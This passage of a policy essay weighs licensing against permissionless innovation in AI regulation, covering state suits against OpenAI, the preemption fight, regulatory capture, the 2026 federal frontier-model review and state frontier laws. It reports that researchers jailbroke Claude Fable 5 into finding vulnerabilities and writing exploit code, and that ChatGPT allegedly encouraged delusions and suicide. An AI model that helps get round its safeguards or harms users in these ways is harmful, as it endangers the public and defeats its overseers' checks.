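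Under this scheme, the maker of a medical chatbot would have to justify it, not just explain how it works, for instance by showing that it used only relevant data and treated patients fairly. The authority would publish the justification or a summary of it, and reconsider the risks from time to time. Malgieri and Pasquale also want to keep lawsuits and audits, because a licensed developer can still cause harm.

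Malgieri and Pasquale also point out that late enforcement can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app. They think the authority was right, but some users depended on the products and suffered distress when they lost them. If the authority had judged the products before release, no users would have depended on them yet.

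In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) repeats his "guilty until proven innocent" complaint against such defaults and adds that people generally reject that standard as unfair to individuals. The comparison is weak when applied to companies. The presumption of innocence protects people from punishment by the state, and a company waiting for a licence is not being punished. In the United States, drug makers and nuclear reactor builders must already show that their products are safe enough before anyone may use them.

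The practical objections are better. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that lawyers propose AI rules that may be technically impossible. Malgieri and Pasquale admit that their standard may not seem workable now, and suggest starting with the largest companies. One version would apply to systems that already affect more than a million people. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release, so under that threshold the authority could again be judging a product that many people depended on.

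American courts might also treat some licensing as a restriction on speech. Malgieri and Pasquale compare their licences to parade permits, which cities may require for public safety. They cite a 2021 case in which an Illinois court applied an intermediate standard of review, rather than the strictest, to a law restricting the facial recognition company Clearview AI. That case concerned the collection of facial data, and a court might give more protection to a chatbot that produces text.

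Kaminski lists unlawfulness by default among several proposals scholars have made, but does not endorse it. She notes that none of the AI laws she studied contained a true licensing system. She calls conditional licensing "potentially useful". Under such a system, a regulator would permit an AI system only for certain uses or with certain safeguards, and could withdraw permission if the company broke the conditions. In the abstract of the 2022 version, Kaminski describes her article as "largely" diagnostic. Her main criticism is that lawmakers usually assume people will adopt AI and only ask how to reduce its risks, when sometimes nobody should use a system at all.

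### The state suits against OpenAI

Both sides can cite lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

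Defenders of permissionless innovation see these cases as the ex post system at work. Officials took a powerful company to court without needing a licensing agency, and they used an old legal claim, that a company misled its customers about safety. Attorneys general can also act for many people at once, so no single family has to pay for the whole lawsuit. If OpenAI wins, defenders can add that a ban would have punished it for something it did not do.

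Critics can point out that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the states sued almost four years later. If the allegations are true, people died or became seriously ill in the meantime, and damages cannot undo that. Claims that a company misled customers also depend on what it told them, so a company that promised less might escape such claims even if its product were equally dangerous.

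The suits are a favourable test for ex post remedies, because the alleged injuries are severe and the victims' families know which product was involved. Even so, proving that a chatbot's words caused a suicide may be difficult. A win for the states would show that courts can deal with visible injuries from a known product, but it would be little evidence that they can help the patients who don't know a biased algorithm passed them over.

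### The dispute over preemption

Much of the law that victims would use, including most injury law, is state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has therefore become a test of the defenders' support for ex post remedies. Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" on AI regulation in May 2024. He recommended it to Congress's Joint Economic Committee the next month, asking in his testimony for a pause on "burdensome new AI regulations".

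In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a version of the idea as part of a large budget bill. The provision would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (R Street Institute, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, 2025). The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Consumer groups complained that the moratorium would take away remedies while Congress offered nothing in their place. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, replied that states could still pass "technology-neutral" rules. On that reading, a state could have kept suing AI companies under its general consumer deception law, but it could not have enforced a law like California's SB 243, which requires safety protocols when companion chatbots talk to minors. It probably also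 could not have written a special rule to help victims prove that an AI system had injured them, like the one the European Commission proposed. The moratorium would have kept the old remedies, but the consumer groups were right that it would have stopped states from repairing them where they fit AI badly.

The defenders mainly argued that companies cannot follow dozens of conflicting laws. Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related measures pending in 2025 and predicted the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". Most bills fail, however, and in *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count over 1,200 introduced in the states that year and almost 150 enacted. That many laws is still a lot for a small company to read, and Bradford's work supports this worry, since she attributes part of Europe's weakness to its divided market.

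A single federal standard would meet this concern without leaving a gap. A writer for the American Enterprise Institute defended the moratorium as a way to get such a standard, arguing that Congress avoids hard decisions as long as it can point to activity in the states. The record on privacy suggests that Congress can avoid them for a very long time. Thierer himself titled a January 2024 article *My 2024 Tech Policy Prediction is Same as Always: No Legislative Action*.

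## Regulatory capture and the federal review of frontier models in 2026

Regulatory capture occurs when companies influence legislators to pass laws, or to pass none, at the public's expense. Defenders of permissionless innovation expect it mainly from licensing, while many critics worry more about companies blocking new rules. In 2026 the federal government began reviewing frontier models without a statute written for the purpose, and both sides found support for their fears in that review.

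### How licensing can favour large companies

Defenders of permissionless innovation first point to the fixed costs of licensing. An applicant needs lawyers, testers and auditors however many customers it has. If these cost $5 million a year, they would take up half of a start-up's $10 million revenue, but only 0.05 percent of a large company's $10 billion. The large company may gain more than it spends if the cost keeps competitors out of the market.

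Large companies can also help write the rules. Officials drafting a technical standard need advice from people who understand the technology, and many of those people work for the companies the standard will cover. These experts can recommend tests their employers already run. A start-up with a different design may then have to pass tests that make little sense for it.

Nick Gillespie made this case in *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason in June 2026. He recalled Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission that a larger company like his "inherently just has the resources to go do" what extra rules require, while a smaller one might struggle. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* applies the argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants mandatory safety rules. It says a ten-person start-up could not staff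 the compliance work, and that limits on open models would push their users towards paid services like Anthropic's.

The mechanism is plausible, but a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, so its motives do not show whether the rule is good. The cost argument is strongest for small developers. A company that trains frontier models already spends so much on computing that $5 million would hardly affect whether it entered the market.

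### Capture by keeping rules away

A company can also gain from having no rules, because it saves the cost of precautions. It can get this benefit just by delaying rules, without designing a complicated standard that suits it.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of regulatory capture in AI, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers pay attention to, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. Officials' deference to high-status companies and influence over the media each came up in 7. These counts don't measure how often companies succeeded in influencing policy through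 these channels.

These sums have since grown. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, covering AI and many other issues, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules for AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's frontier-AI law. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million into state elections. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

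AI companies are therefore funding both supporters and opponents of strict rules, and in these early figures most of the election money came from opponents. This is a problem for the view that only regulation creates a risk of capture. But spending does not show that the effort succeeded, and the Senate still rejected the moratorium on state AI laws.

Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) notes that some people in both political parties have direct financial interests in the AI supply chain.

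### From Claude Mythos to Executive Order 14409

The events of 2026 began on April 7, when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to a group of large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

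No law required this, so defenders can cite it as proof that developers have reasons of their own to be careful. But it also left one company to decide who could use a powerful tool first, and a less cautious developer could have released a similar model to everyone.

In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump dropped a planned order on voluntary review. According to the legal publication Lawfare, one objection was that voluntary review could become de facto licensing, in which companies need government approval that no law formally requires.

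Trump then signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Under its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials had 60 days to set up a review in several steps:

- Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
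- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
- The government and the developer work together to choose those partners.

The order also states that its section on the review does not authorize a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. On paper, the order was compatible with permissionless innovation, because a developer could decline the review and still release its model.

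Critics thought the order too weak or too vague. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, wrote that it created the basis for a workable system but did not make it mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials used a different power.

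### The withdrawal of two models in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

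The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

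Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, also played down the danger, saying such information was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers.

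Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

The legal basis was doubtful. A Harvard Law Review essay argued that neither the export statute nor the regulations establish that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

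The government asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on June 26 the company released the model only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved the broad release in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

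### The unpublished framework

In early August the White House presented leading AI companies with the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of its contents, citing people familiar with it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but one source said it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, which can last 30 days, the developer's employees may have only limited access to the model. That limit could reduce the risk of harm before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

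The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it explicitly places no restriction on open models after their release. Developers of open models, including Chinese developers whose models worry Washington, therefore avoid a review. But some smaller companies told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models because those looked "government-approved".

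Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organization, argues that the June order and the secret framework together amount to de facto licensing. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner returned to the subject in Lawfare with *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Thierer had already used nearly the same words in August, when he told Nolan that officials were concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

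They are right about June, when Lutnick's letter required a licence for two models. The August framework is a less clear case, because a developer can legally refuse to take part. OpenAI's compliance over GPT-5.6 suggests that companies will hesitate to refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic, but it doesn't show what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused.

The administration returned to public voluntary promises on September 29, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and strong internal controls. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord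 as in many ways a positive step. The accord fits the defenders' preference for soft law, but it did not repeal the powers officials had used in June.

### Arbitrary power and the missing statute

Defenders of permissionless innovation saw the June order as the arbitrary state power they had warned about. Thierer and Chilson (2026) argued in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* that the order was worse than a formal licensing agency, because companies could not tell what would provoke the government. They predicted that companies would delay new models, depriving the public of useful tools. Neil Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, another group that favours light regulation.

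They also suspect that the episode might help Anthropic, which could now offer formal licensing as the reasonable alternative to export controls. They quote David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Retaliation is at least as plausible an explanation as capture by Anthropic. The order took away Anthropic's newest products, and it came from an administration that was fighting the company in court. In February, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

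Kevin Frazier's objection in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026) does not depend on anyone's motives. He said that people should be able to learn the rules in advance, and that officials should act only with clear authority and treat like cases alike. The June order failed on all three counts, since other companies offered models with advanced cyber abilities and received no such letter.

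Critics of the hands-off default agree that the order was arbitrary but blame this on a lack of preparation. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said in remarks quoted by PYMNTS that officials had dismissed the risks and so had hired none of the experts they needed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models may need licensing, but objects that officials had no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. On this account, a government that declines to write rules will still act when alarmed, using whatever powers it has.

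Rasser notes that in June one company's claim, which outsiders had no way to check, led the government to shut down another company's products. He raises this in response to the common objection that AI companies would capture a review agency. He wants Congress to create an agency with its own experts, emergency powers and safeguards against capture.

The June episode gives the critics good evidence that having no statute does not guarantee freedom to innovate, but weaker evidence that a statute would have prevented the shutdown. Officials used an existing export law and could use it again after Congress passed an AI law, unless the new law limited that power. Conner addresses this by asking for disclosure, court review and a possible congressional veto whenever the government restricts a model, whatever authority it cites.

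Many of the opponents now want Congress to act. Thierer and Chilson asked for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety" with clear standards and civilian control. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Cato's Londono (2026) wants a single federal statute that preempts state laws. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. They still disagree about whether the statute should grant this power, and Thierer and Chilson warn against it.

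Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, has proposed ways to check developers without a licensing agency. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggested that private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, could certify developers that chose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. More recently, he and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, called for mandatory safety audits by outside experts. Published standards and independent auditors would have given officials a better basis for action than a rival's report.

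*The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile article in the newsletter The Dossier, makes the usual regulatory capture objection to the audit proposal. It says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could easily absorb the fixed costs while small teams could not. It also complains that Anthropic pays one of the proposal's two authors. The conflict of interest matters, but whether the complaint about costs holds depends on which companies would need an audit.

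### State laws for the largest developers

Some states have already limited their frontier-AI laws to a few companies. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

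New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and the same revenue threshold, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier-AI law focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws require developers to disclose what they are doing but do not create a licensing authority that must approve each model.

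The thresholds address much of the argument about fixed costs. A ten-person start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no obligations under California's frontier rules, and for a company with $500 million in revenue, $5 million of compliance work would take only 1 percent of that revenue. Companies might hesitate to grow past the threshold, but few are likely to turn down large revenues to avoid publishing a safety framework.

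Small companies could still suffer indirectly. If the law made a large developer stop releasing its models' weights, start-ups that built on those models would have to find another supplier. Disclosure duties are much less likely to cause this than a power to block releases. A legislature could also lower the threshold later, and the companies already covered might encourage it to.

Thresholds that limit duties to the largest developers make it harder to use regulation against start-ups, but they do less to stop those developers from pressing for rules that require little of them. Because only a few companies are covered, officials may depend on them to explain what a good safety framework contains. California lets each developer write its own framework, which leaves room for new methods but may reward a company for promising little. A $1 million penalty is only 0.2 percent of revenue for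 the smallest company subject to the framework duty, and a far smaller share for the largest.
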